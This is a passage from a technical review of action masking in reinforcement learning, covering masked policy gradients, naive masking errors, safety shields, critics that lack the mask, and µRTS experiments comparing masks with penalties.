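# Action masking in reinforcement learning and its effect on learned policies and value estimates

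## What an action mask is and where it enters the learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An action mask is a rule that marks which actions the program may pick in each situation; every other action gets probability zero before the program draws its next action. Game-playing systems use masks to exclude illegal moves, factory schedulers use them to exclude moves that a planner thinks pointless, and safety researchers use them to keep a simulated agent away from lava. The technique takes a few lines of code, and early papers described it in only a few sentences, as Huang and Ontañón (2020) point out in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. But masking affects most of the quantities that the program learns from.

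### States, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the environment is in some state s, and the learning program, called the agent, picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and returns a number, the reward. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) uses a car paint shop as a test problem. Cars arrive in some order of colours and pass through a buffer of parallel lanes. The state holds the contents of the buffer and the next few colours, an action stores a car in one of the lanes or takes one out, and the aim is to change colour as rarely as possible.

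A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with each later reward multiplied by one more factor of the discount γ, which is usually a little below one. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return.

Three quantities measure how good a position or a move is under a given policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return from s onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes a first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better a is than the policy's average behaviour in s. Anything that changes the policy, a mask included, can change all three. Action values also obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

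Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the reward and a′ is the next action. Learning algorithms turn this into a backup, a rule that moves the estimate for (s, a) toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate of what follows.

Real problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it. A policy network reads the state and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because an exponential is never zero, a network without a mask gives every action a nonzero probability in every state.

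Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy network directly, raising the log-probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering it for those that turned out worse. Value-based methods such as the deep Q-network (DQN) learn Q and pick the action with the highest estimate.

On-policy methods also need actions drawn from the current policy, while off-policy methods can learn from older data or another agent's behaviour. Sarsa and Q-learning, classic value-based examples of each, differ in one term of their updates. When the agent arrives in s′, Sarsa backs up the value of the action the agent takes there, while Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent takes it.

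Much of the research on masks uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy policy-gradient method. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. In each round, the agent acts with its current policy and records what happens. A value network estimates V, and the program uses those estimates to compute an advantage for each recorded action. It then goes over the same data several times. For each action, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's, and adjusts the policy to increase the product. To keep the policy from changing too sharply, PPO also computes the product with the ratio clipped to a narrow band around one, and uses the smaller of the two products. Huang and Ontañón clip the ratio at 0.8 and 1.2. They also add an entropy bonus, a small term (weight 0.01) that favours policies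 that spread probability over many actions, so that the agent does not stop exploring too soon. Each round also fits the value network to the new returns.

### The mask as a function

In theory, an MDP can have a different set of actions for each state, but a neural network has a fixed number of outputs, as Stappert and colleagues note. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) add in *Confessions of a Masked MDP* that graphics processors are fast when they apply one operation to a whole array of states and actions, and action sets of varying size don't fit neatly into such an array. Programmers therefore give the network an output for every action that could ever be available and block the ones that are unavailable in the current state.

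The full list can be enormous. Huang and Ontañón cite OpenAI's system for the team battle game Dota 2, whose full discrete action space has 1,837,080 actions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) calculate this number in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* by multiplying 30 primary actions (attack, move, cast a certain spell) by 4 delays, 189 target units and 81 positions on a grid. This is an upper bound. When they counted the actions available in two games against the human team OG, they found an average of 8.1 primary actions and between 8,000 and 80,000 full actions depending on the character, or roughly 0.4 to 4.4 percent of the list.

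Formally, a mask is a function m(s, a) that equals 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 if it is disallowed. Call the network's own distribution over all actions the unmasked policy, π. The allowed mass Z(s) is the total probability that π gives to allowed actions in s. The masked policy is then

π_m(a | s) = m(s, a) · π(a | s) / Z(s)

Masking sets the probabilities of disallowed actions to zero and scales up the rest in proportion until they sum to one, so the odds between any two allowed actions stay the same. The formula divides by Z(s), the total probability of the allowed actions before masking, so every state needs at least one allowed action to keep Z(s) above zero. Programs usually get the same result by replacing the logits of disallowed actions with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, before the softmax. In Huang and Ontañón's toy example, four actions have equal logits,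 so each has probability 0.25. Blocking one makes Z(s) 0.75 and raises the probability of each of the other three to 0.33.

In practice, a mask often covers only some components of an action. Huang and Ontañón's experiments use μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which each action has eight components, including which unit acts, what it does and in which direction. Their mask covers only two, the acting unit and the target of an attack, so the agent can still pair a legal unit with an impossible direction. OpenAI filtered the primary actions in Dota 2 but left some invalid targets selectable, and an agent that picked one did nothing that turn. The claim that a masked agent never tries invalid choices is therefore true only for the components that the mask covers.

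### Where the mask acts

The obvious place is sampling. The agent draws from π_m, so a disallowed action never reaches the environment.

The second place is the update. A policy-gradient method needs the log-probability of each action taken, and for an allowed action the masked version is log π(a | s) − log Z(s). The extra term depends on the network's weights, so dropping it changes the gradient. Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed from π_m is the correct one for the masked policy. Computing it from π while sampling from π_m is naive masking, one of the variants they test. PPO adds a practical demand: the old and the new probability in its ratio must both come from the masked policy, under the same mask, so the program has to store the mask along with the state or be able to rebuild it. (Berner and colleagues also use the word for something else. Some primary actions ignore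 some of the parameters, and the team masks those parameters out of the gradient because they would add only noise. That is a mask on the learning signal, and it has no effect on what the agent may do.)

A program can compute the entropy bonus from either the masked or the unmasked policy, and the choice affects which behaviour the bonus encourages. In the Dota 2 example, with 8 of 30 primary actions allowed, the entropy of the masked policy is at most ln 8, about 2.1, and the bonus favours variety among those eight. The entropy of the unmasked policy can reach ln 30, about 3.4, and a network can get most of that bonus by spreading probability over the 22 actions that the agent cannot take. If the mask leaves a single action, the masked entropy is zero whatever the logits are, so a bonus computed from it has no effect in that state.

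In policy-gradient methods, the mask rescales the action distribution over the allowed actions. Value-based methods have no distribution to rescale, so they take a maximum over the allowed actions instead (*No Prior Mask*, 2023). *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists three places where DQN applies the mask. Random exploration samples from the allowed actions, greedy selection considers only those actions, and the backup takes its maximum over the actions allowed in the next state. These are separate pieces of code, so a programmer can easily mask action selection and forget the backup. PPO takes no such maximum, but its value network is fitted to the returns that the masked policy earned, so the mask affects V through the data.

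The mask can enter last at evaluation, when the trained policy is run. Stappert and colleagues treat keeping the mask on as the obvious choice. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, observe that this is not always possible, since many deployment settings have no function that computes which actions are valid. Training without a restriction and adding it afterward can also hurt performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares the two approaches on control tasks that include cruise control and an oil pump, and finds that agents trained under a safety filter did better than agents given the filter only after training. The proposed explanation is that an agent trained freely may have settled on an unsafe strategy that the filter then keeps interrupting.

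### Penalties and overrides

Two other devices serve much the same purpose, and the literature does not always keep them apart from masks.

A penalty leaves the disallowed action available but gives it a negative reward. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The agent has to take the action to learn to avoid it, which lengthens training. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess, relates penalties to masks by considering what happens as the penalty grows. A finite penalty only discourages an action, but as the penalty grows without bound, the optimal policy gives the action zero probability, as a mask would. This limit describes the optimal policy and gives little indication of how, or whether, training reaches it.

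Reboul and colleagues go further and call penalties fundamentally flawed as a way of learning which actions are permitted. Whether an action is permitted is fixed, so one attempt could settle it, but a penalty mixes that information into a noisy reward signal that takes many attempts to average out. They consider problems where computing the mask is the most demanding step, such as checking a building design by simulation. Where the mask is easy to compute, the agent doesn't need to learn it, so the case for a penalty is even weaker.

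An override acts after the agent picks an action, with a separate component swapping that action for another if it is disallowed. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish replacement, where the substitute can be a random safe action or a fixed fallback, from projection, where it is the closest safe action by some measure of distance. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe all such arrangements with a function of the policy and the state that determines the executed action. Their examples include the formula for a masked policy, with Z(s). An override that kept redrawing from π until it drew an allowed action would produce the same behaviour as a mask.

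An override and a mask differ in what the learning algorithm receives. An override creates two actions, the chosen one and the executed one, and the designer has to decide which to learn from. Krasowski and colleagues list four options: the chosen action, the chosen action with a penalty, the executed action, or both. Learning from the executed action credits the reward to the action that produced it, but that action did not come from the agent's policy, which is a problem for on-policy methods. With a mask over discrete actions, the chosen action is also the executed one, so the designer does not have to make this decision.

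*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) describes a safety component, called a shield, that can either mask unsafe actions before the agent chooses or override an unsafe choice afterward. If the shield overrides an unsafe choice and the agent credits the resulting reward to that choice, the agent may learn to value the unsafe action highly, because a safe action was always executed in its place. Punishing the unsafe choice helps, but doesn't guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the override has to stay on after training, whether or not the unsafe choice is punished.

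### Three reasons for disallowing an action

A mask is an array of zeros and ones that doesn't record why each zero is there. A zero can have at least three possible reasons, which lead to very different outcomes under mask removal, meaning when a policy is run without the mask it trained with.

Sometimes the rules make an action impossible. The paint shop agent cannot store a car in a full lane, and a Dota 2 player cannot buy an item without enough gold. If the agent selects such an action anyway, the environment usually does nothing, so the agent wastes a step but the choice has no other effect. Wasted steps can add up. A μRTS game in Huang and Ontañón's set-up lasts at most 200 steps, and an agent that always takes its top-scoring action will repeat an impossible one for as long as the state it sees stays the same. How the environment responds is a design decision, however, and some designs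 are harsher. Reboul and colleagues model a disallowed action as a fall into a state with no reward and no exit, and *VAM* ends the episode, so under either convention an impossible action is as bad for the agent as a fatal one.

In other cases, the designer masks actions that are possible but that they judge useless. Stappert and colleagues give the example of an inventory manager who masks production quantities above twice the previous period's demand, knowing that they will leave goods unsold. Removing the mask lets the agent order those quantities and fill the warehouse, but it might in principle also help, because the manager's rule of thumb may be wrong. Stappert and colleagues warn that overly restrictive masks can lock the agent out of better solutions. Because the agent never tried those solutions during training, nothing it learned would particularly lead it to them once the mask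 is removed.

The last reason to mask an action is that it is forbidden, even though it is possible and perhaps even rewarding. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and once the valve opens it must stay open for at least three seconds, so their shield blocks opening it above 93 litres. Without the shield, the valve could still open at 95 litres, and up to 6 litres could flow in before it could be closed, enough to overflow the tank. Removing this kind of mask has real consequences because the environment carries out forbidden actions like any others.

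*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea in grid worlds, using a Boolean mask at every training step to block moves whose computed risk exceeds a threshold. In one grid world, the agent must cross slippery ground beside lava, and the threshold determines how far from the lava it must stay. In another, it must avoid an adversary. The paper describes a benefit of the shield here: the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid being caught. An agent trained this way has had little chance to learn avoidance, which it would need without the shield.

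Many masks mix these reasons. Zabounidis and colleagues define a valid action as one that is both applicable and safe, so their mask assigns zero both to descending a staircase that is not there and to walking into lava. This does no harm during training because the agent takes neither action. Anyone who plans to run the policy without its mask has to find the rule that produced each zero and check what the environment does when the agent picks that action.

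## When the gradient of a masked policy is correct

A policy-gradient method estimates the direction in which changing the network's weights raises the expected return fastest. A mask alters the network's output before the agent chooses an action, so the usual estimate might no longer point in that direction. Huang and Ontañón prove in one paragraph that it does if the gradient is computed from the masked policy. Most of the difficulty is in the conditions for this result, several of which the proof doesn't state.

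### Four equal logits

In their example, the agent picks one of four actions, a₀ to a₃, receives a reward of 1 whichever it picks, and the episode ends. The network consists only of four trainable logits, all initially equal to 1, so softmax gives each action a probability of 0.25.

For a softmax policy, a small increase in the logit lᵢ changes the log-probability of the chosen action a at the rate

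∂ log π(a) / ∂lᵢ = 1[i = a] − π(i)

where 1[i = a] equals one for the chosen action and zero for the others. Suppose the agent draws a₀. Its return is 1, so the gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. The update raises the logit of a₀ and lowers the other three.

If a₂ is now disallowed, softmax receives [1, 1, M, 1] with M = −10⁸. The exponential of M is too small for the computer to represent, so it becomes exactly zero, and the other three actions each get a probability of one third. If the agent again draws a₀, the gradient is [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The entry for a₂ is zero because the network's logit for a₂ no longer affects the output, so this update cannot change that logit, whichever action the agent draws.

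Each vector is the contribution of a single sampled action. Huang and Ontañón write both with an expectation sign, but the average over all possible samples is zero with or without the mask, because every action gives the same reward and so no policy can do better than another.

The exact value of M hardly matters if it is far below every other logit. Zabounidis and colleagues use −20 in one calculation because they need disallowed actions to keep a tiny positive probability. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) instead adds the logarithm of the mask to each logit. This logarithm is zero for an allowed action and tends to minus infinity for a disallowed one. The paper's next formula, however, omits the division by Z(s), so allowed actions keep their unmasked probabilities. In the four-action example, those probabilities would sum to 0.75.

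### Proposition 1 and its proof

Huang and Ontañón's Proposition 1 states that the gradient computed from the masked probabilities is the policy gradient of the masked policy. Written out, with J for the expected return and Gₜ for the return from step t onward,

∇J(π_m) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π_m(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ ]

where the expectation runs over episodes that the agent generates with π_m.

The proof relies on the policy gradient theorem, a standard result that gives this formula for any policy whose probabilities are differentiable in the weights. For a fixed state s, masking either leaves each logit unchanged or replaces it with the constant M. Both operations are differentiable, and so is softmax, so the masked policy is differentiable in the weights and the theorem applies. The logarithm of zero never comes up because the formula uses only the log-probabilities of actions that the agent took.

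The textbook derivation of the theorem shows what the proposition depends on. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each transition. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the weights. The gradient of the expected return is then the average of the return times the gradient of those terms. (Rewards earned before step t average out, which leaves Gₜ. Strictly, each term also carries a factor γᵗ, but programs commonly drop it, so even an unmasked update is only approximately the gradient of the discounted return.) Like the rules of the game, the mask affects which episodes occur but does not change when the weights change.

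The update improves the return of the masked policy. Proposition 1 does not cover the return that the network would earn without its mask, which is a different function of the weights. The best possible result is therefore the best policy that the mask permits. If a mask blocks an action worth 10 and allows one worth 1, the correct gradient will lead to the one worth 1. Stappert and colleagues describe some masks that enforce provably optimal actions and others that keep the agent within a fixed distance of what a heuristic recommends. Proposition 1 holds for both kinds, although the second may lower the best achievable return and the first does not.

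A correct gradient also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best permitted policy. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gradient of a masked policy shrinks to zero if the return is smooth enough and the learning rate falls on a suitable schedule. The policy then settles at a stationary point, which may be only a local optimum. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) claim that their version of the masked gradient converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect. They cite the policy gradient theorem, but that theorem only gives the direction of the gradient, not where following it leads. Their remark that the unmasked policy will generally differ from one trained without a shield is better supported, because training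 adjusts the unmasked policy only so that its masked version does well.

### The allowed-mass identity

For an allowed action, log π_m(a | s) is log π(a | s) minus the logarithm of the allowed mass, so the gradients satisfy

∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ log π_m(a | s) + ∇ log Z(s)

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski et al., 2024) proves the same identity for continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum over allowed actions.

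The last term has a simple form when the weights are the logits themselves. Z(s) is the sum of the exponentials of the allowed logits divided by the sum over all logits, so its logarithm is a difference of two terms, and differentiating each gives

∂ log Z / ∂lᵢ = π_m(i) − π(i)

In the four-logit example, this difference is 1/3 − 1/4 = 0.083 for each allowed action and 0 − 1/4 = −0.25 for a₂. Subtracting Huang and Ontañón's two gradients gives the same vector, [0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083]. A step in this direction moves probability from disallowed to allowed actions. With a step size of one, it would raise Z from 0.75 to about 0.81.

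Renormalizing the probabilities is enough to set the gradient of a disallowed logit to zero, provided that the program differentiates through the renormalization. Huang and Ontañón comment that this zero seems to be a further effect of masking, but it follows from the identity. The unmasked gradient for that logit and the gradient of log Z are both −π(i), so subtracting one from the other leaves zero.

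### What naive masking adds (author's working)

Naive masking samples from π_m but differentiates log π. The identity gives the size of the error. Fix a state, let the agent draw a from π_m, and weight each gradient by Q(s, a), the expected return of taking a and following the masked policy afterwards. Then

E[∇ log π(a | s) · Q(s, a)] = E[∇ log π_m(a | s) · Q(s, a)] + V(s) · ∇ log Z(s)

Since ∇ log Z(s) is the same for every action, it can be moved outside the expectation, leaving the average of Q under the masked policy, which is V(s). The first term on the right is the correct gradient for that state, and the second is the extra term that naive masking adds.

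In the four-logit example, the correct average gradient is zero, while the naive one is [0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083]. This error doesn't change the masked policy because it raises all three allowed logits equally. With unequal logits, the error does change the masked policy. If three actions have unmasked probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the last is disallowed, and both allowed actions give a reward of 1, the error is [0.15, 0.05, −0.2]. The first action's logit rises three times as much as the second's although neither action is better, so the policy drifts toward whichever allowed action is already more probable.

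The effect of the extra term also depends on the sign of V(s). When returns are positive, the term lowers the disallowed logits, so the unmasked policy learns to avoid disallowed actions, which the correct gradient does not train it to do directly. In a task with a negative reward at every step, returns are negative, so the term raises those logits and the unmasked policy puts more probability on the actions that the mask blocks.

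Most policy-gradient implementations subtract a baseline b(s), an estimate of the state's value, from the return. The probabilities of the allowed actions sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting b(s) therefore doesn't change the correct term, but it changes the error to (V(s) − b(s)) · ∇ log Z(s). A value network that starts near zero removes little of this error early in training, and a more accurate one removes more. An exact baseline removes the error on average over fresh samples, but individual updates still contain the extra noise, and the baseline does not correct PPO's probability ratio.

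Yang and colleagues also warn that naive masking can lead to suboptimal policies, but for a different reason. They treat naive masking as an off-policy method, because π_m collects the data while the program updates π. Such methods need data on every action that π might take, and the mask prevents some of that data from being collected. This explains why naive masking cannot be relied on to find the best unmasked policy. However, the missing data does not matter if the designer plans to keep the mask on and so wants the best masked policy. In that case, the harm comes from the extra term, which a good baseline can shrink.

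### What the mask has to satisfy

The first requirement is that the program use the same mask when it samples and when it updates. Naive masking violates this requirement. So does an update that blocks an action the agent took, which can happen if the program rebuilds the mask from a later state. The recorded action then gets a log-probability of around −10⁸, and its logit receives no gradient, so a good outcome cannot reinforce it.

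Large language models run into this problem when trained by reinforcement learning. Each action is the choice of the next token, a word or part of one, and developers often mask the choice by restricting it to the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p sampling). If the training code then computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the sampling and training distributions cover different actions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains that this mismatch destabilizes training. DeepSeek's engineers store the set of tokens left after truncation at each step and apply it again during the update. They report that this, combined with top-p sampling, keeps the model's language consistent. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same remedy but doesn't need it, because it turns truncation off and samples from the full vocabulary.

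When a shield rejects unsafe actions and makes the agent draw again, the update doesn't receive the mask or Z(s), which it needs to compute log π_m. Yang and colleagues conclude that rejection-based shields rule out the correct gradient. The obstacle is smaller when there are few actions, because the program can query the shield about each one and rebuild the mask.

A state with no allowed action leaves the masked policy undefined, but the code may not raise an error. If the program overwrites all four logits with −10⁸, softmax gives each action a probability of 0.25, so the agent picks a disallowed action at random. The gradient for that step is zero because every logit is now a constant. Using minus infinity instead of −10⁸ produces an invalid number, which is easier to notice. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) handle this case by switching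 to a default policy whenever their mask leaves no action.

Combining masks makes it more likely that a state has no allowed actions. Stappert and colleagues define two ways to combine two masks. The first allows an action only if both masks do, so it can block every action even when each mask alone leaves several. The second gives one mask priority, applying it in every state where it blocks anything and using the other mask only in the remaining states. If neither mask ever blocks every action, this combination doesn't either.

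The proof of Proposition 1 also assumes that the mask does not depend on the weights being trained. Suppose a network scores each action and the mask allows only actions that score above 0.5. The only allowed action has a return of 1, and a masked action with a return of 10 scores 0.49. If the masked action's score rose to 0.51 and the two actions had equal logits, the expected return would jump from 1 to 5.5. But the gradient with respect to that score is zero at both 0.49 and 0.51, because a tiny change at either value leaves the mask unchanged. Gradient ascent therefore has no signal to raise the score past the threshold. An update made for other reasons can also carry a score across the threshold and cause a sudden drop in expected return.

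Top-p and top-k masks have this problem too, since they come from the model's own probabilities. Storing the mask ensures that sampling and updating use the same set of tokens, but the gradient then treats that set as fixed and leaves out the effect of tokens entering or leaving it.

One solution is to learn the mask separately. Shperberg and colleagues keep a table of state-action pairs that have proved catastrophic and block each of them from then on. The policy gradient does not update the table, so the mask is fixed between additions and the proposition holds. Each new entry changes the objective slightly, however, and recorded actions must be evaluated with the mask that was in force when the agent took them. The table works only when states recur exactly. A trained classifier would generalize to new states, but it would sometimes block safe actions, and Shperberg and colleagues point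 out that errors in a shield can discard optimal ones. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, which uses data to estimate which actions to eliminate, cites Huang and Ontañón's result and infers that masking will not disrupt training. That result supports only the narrower claim that the gradient is correct for the masked policy, even if the estimate has wrongly eliminated a good action and the policy can no longer take it.

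Yang and colleagues instead use a soft mask, which multiplies each action's probability by the probability that the action is safe and then rescales. A mask of zeros and ones is the special case in which the safety of every action is certain. Because the safety estimate varies smoothly, a gradient can pass through it. However, an action with a small but nonzero safety estimate remains possible, and Yang and colleagues have to add a separate loss term to discourage unsafe policies.

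Finally, the mask should be a function of the state, but in many problems it isn't. Roads close, motors fail and products sell out, so a state that records only the agent's position or the customer's profile does not determine which actions are available. The designer can in principle add the mask to the state, but with n actions this can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ. Chandak and colleagues test a simulated robot with 16 unreliable motors, where the factor is 65,536, and a recommender with 100 products, where it is about 10³⁰.

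*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) develops a model that avoids this growth. In each state, the environment draws the set of available actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on that state. An optimal policy then needs only one ranking of the actions per state and takes the highest-ranked action available. Chandak and colleagues derive the policy gradient for this model. It is the usual masked gradient averaged over the possible sets, and the agent can estimate it without knowing how likely each set is. The network doesn't need the mask as an input, as long as the softmax applies it.

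This no longer holds when the available actions depend on the past. In one of Stappert and colleagues' test problems, the agent manages peaks in electrical load and may use only a limited number of turn-off operations. A mask that enforces the limit depends on how many operations the agent has used. If the state leaves out that count, the same state can come with different masks and different expected returns. By this report's own derivation, the gradient formula still holds if the program uses complete returns and stored masks, because the derivation treats the mask as part of the environment. Any method that looks up the value of a state fails, however, because that value is no longer a single number. The network also cannot adapt its choices to a count that is missing from its input.

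### A critic that cannot see the mask

PPO and similar methods use the estimates of the value network, also called the critic, both as the baseline and in place of rewards that the agent has not yet collected. Hiding the mask from the critic affects these two uses very differently.

When used as a baseline, a critic that does not take the mask as input adds noise but no bias to the correct gradient. For example, in some state action A gives a reward of 10, while B and C give 2 each. A is unavailable half the time, and the agent nearly always takes it when it can. A critic given only the state learns a value of about 6. When A is unavailable, B and C both return 4 less than the critic predicts, so the update lowers the probability of whichever one the agent tried. These updates cancel when averaged over many draws. A critic that also received the mask would predict 2 when A is unavailable,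 and the update would be zero.

Chandak and colleagues build such a set-aware baseline by averaging the estimated values of the available actions. They prove that the gradient remains unbiased under any weighted mixture of this baseline and an ordinary state-only one, and they adjust the weights during training to reduce the variance. In a San Francisco routing task and in the robot's maze, the weight on the set-aware baseline moved toward zero. The reward in both tasks comes mostly from reaching the goal, so knowing which actions are available helps little, and the set-aware baseline adds parameters to estimate. In the product recommender, where the available products largely determine the profit, the set-aware baseline received a much larger weight than the state-only one.

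Naive masking removes this protection. By the author's calculation, the error term for a given set of available actions is (value under that set − baseline) × ∇ log Z for that set. In the example with A, B and C, the difference is −4 when A is unavailable, so the update raises A's logit even though the agent cannot take A. When A is available, no action is masked, so ∇ log Z is zero and nothing offsets that increase. The bias remains even if the critic's average of 6 is exactly right.

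The critic is also used for bootstrapping. A one-step estimate of the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which relies on the critic for all later rewards. If the environment draws the mask afresh in each state, as in Boutilier and colleagues' model, the right value for s′ is an average over masks, and hiding the mask from the critic doesn't bias the estimate. If the agent's own action affects the next mask, the estimate is biased. Suppose a state is worth 10 with one turn-off operation left and 4 with none. A critic that isn't given the count may predict 7 for both, so the comparison between spending the last operation and saving it omits the 6-point loss from spending it. An unbiased baseline cannot correct this error, because the error depends on the action.

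Estimates depend less on the critic when they include real rewards from more steps. Huang and Ontañón's PPO combines estimates over different numbers of steps and gives the one-step estimate a weight of only 0.03. Their critic also has the necessary information, because its inputs include each unit's owner and current action. When a mask depends on a hidden variable, such as a count or whether a motor is broken, adding that variable to the critic's inputs removes the cause of the bias. This usually requires far fewer inputs than adding the full mask.

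## How masked training differs from training with penalties or no mask

A mask that blocks only useless actions doesn't change which policy is best. An agent without the mask could in principle learn the same policy, with or without a penalty for choosing those actions. In practice, published results range from no measurable difference to almost no learning without the mask.

### Harvesting resources in µRTS

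Huang and Ontañón compare a mask with penalties on a simple task. The agent controls a base and a worker, and the worker has to fetch resources from a nearby mine. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each pickup and 1 for each delivery to the base. The opponent's units stand still, and the game ends after 200 steps or when the resources run out, whichever comes first.

The maps measure 4×4, 10×10, 16×16 and 24×24 cells. The worker always starts near the resources, so a larger map mainly adds ways to choose a wrong action. The agent selects a unit by choosing its cell, and it can usually use only two units, the base and the worker. A random choice of cell has a 2/16 (0.125) chance of finding one of them on the smallest map and a 2/576 (about 0.0034) chance on the largest. The mask removes this difficulty and applies to the choice of both the acting unit and the attack target.

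Masking has a large effect on exploration. Suppose an untrained agent has a worker beside a resource. To harvest, the agent has to select the worker, pick "harvest" from six action types and pick the right one of four directions. The author calculates that the chance of doing this in one step on the largest map is 1 in 13,824 without the mask and 1 in 48 with it. Over 500,000 steps, that is about 36 successes without the mask and more than 10,000 with it.

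Huang and Ontañón trained each agent with PPO for 500,000 steps and repeated every run with four random seeds. Besides the three penalties, they tried a penalty of 0, which amounts to training with no mask. The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes. A run counts as solved when this average reaches 40.

| Map | Return with mask | Share of training to solve, with mask | Return, penalty 0 | Return, penalty 0.01 | Return, penalty 0.1 | Return, penalty 1 |
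|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 8.67% | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 11.13% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 11.47% | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 18.38% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The masked agents reached 40 on every map. They needed about twice as much training to solve the largest map as the smallest, although it has 36 times as many cells. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked nearly as well, with a solving time of 14.32 percent. The averages near 30 probably mean that three of the four runs succeeded and one failed. On the larger maps, none of the penalties produced an average above 1.

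A late first reward can't fully explain why the penalized agents failed, although Huang and Ontañón attribute the failures to agents sometimes struggling to find even that reward. They write that an agent with a penalty of 0.01 on the 10×10 map needed 3.43 percent of its training to find it, but in their table that figure is for a penalty of 1, and the figure for 0.01 is 1.57 percent. Masked agents needed about 0.05 percent on that map, so the penalty did delay the first reward. But 1.57 percent is fewer than 8,000 steps, which left more than 490,000 to learn from the reward. On the 16×16 map, the penalized agents found their first reward after only 0.44 percent of training and still ended with a reward of at most 1.

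Another possible explanation is that agents learned to avoid penalties by selecting their own unit and leaving it idle, since doing nothing is one of the six action types. By the end of training on the 10×10 and 16×16 maps, agents with a nonzero penalty almost never selected an unusable unit, but they collected hardly any resources. With neither a penalty nor a mask, agents on the largest map selected an invalid cell in about 198 of 200 steps.

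A large penalty also outweighs the reward for the task. On the largest map, an untrained agent selects an unusable unit more than 99 percent of the time, so a penalty of 1 subtracts about 199 points per game, while solving the task earns 40. A penalty of 0.01 subtracts about 2 points. The largest penalty gave the lowest return, or tied for it, on every µRTS map, even though *VAM* describes a limit in which an ever larger penalty acts like a mask.

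### More training and other masked updates

Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same task for a million steps, again with four seeds. With twice the training, agents given a penalty of 0.01 earned more than 30 on both the 4×4 and the 10×10 map. Huang and Ontañón's agents had earned 0.5 on the 10×10 map, perhaps partly because their training stopped too early, although the two programs may differ in other ways. Agents trained with the penalty still did poorly on the two larger maps. Raising the penalty to 0.1 reduced both the number of disallowed actions and the return.

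Hou and colleagues mainly compare three ways of training an agent, all of which draw actions from the masked policy. The on-policy version uses the correct gradient for that policy. The off-policy version optimizes the unmasked policy, and corrects for the mismatch by weighting each action by its unmasked probability divided by the masked probability it had when the agent took it. The composite version optimizes both policies, and its gradient is the one that naive masking uses.

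The on-policy version learned fastest. It solved the maps in roughly 3 to 7 percent of training, or 30,000 to 70,000 steps, which is close to the 43,000 to 92,000 steps in Huang and Ontañón's experiment. But its returns were unstable and ended at about 34 on average, while the other two versions reached almost 40. The composite version did best on the largest map, with a return of 37.2. On the smallest map, even the penalty of 0.01 beat the on-policy mask. Zabounidis and colleagues cite this study as evidence that masks outperform penalties by more than 50 percent, which can't be true of the smallest map.

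It is unclear why Hou and colleagues' on-policy agents fell short of 40 when Huang and Ontañón's reached it on every map with half the training. The evidence is four runs per setting on a single task, so the safest conclusion is that agents trained with the correct masked gradient learn quickly but don't always get the best final result. The other two versions got good results with the mask on, even though Hou and colleagues designed them to work without it as well.

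They also argue that naive masking is safe because its gradient belongs to a legitimate composite objective, whose second goal is to make disallowed actions less probable. However, the weight on that goal has the same sign as the advantage of the action taken, so when the advantage is negative, the extra term in naive masking can make disallowed actions more probable.

### The cost of learning the mask

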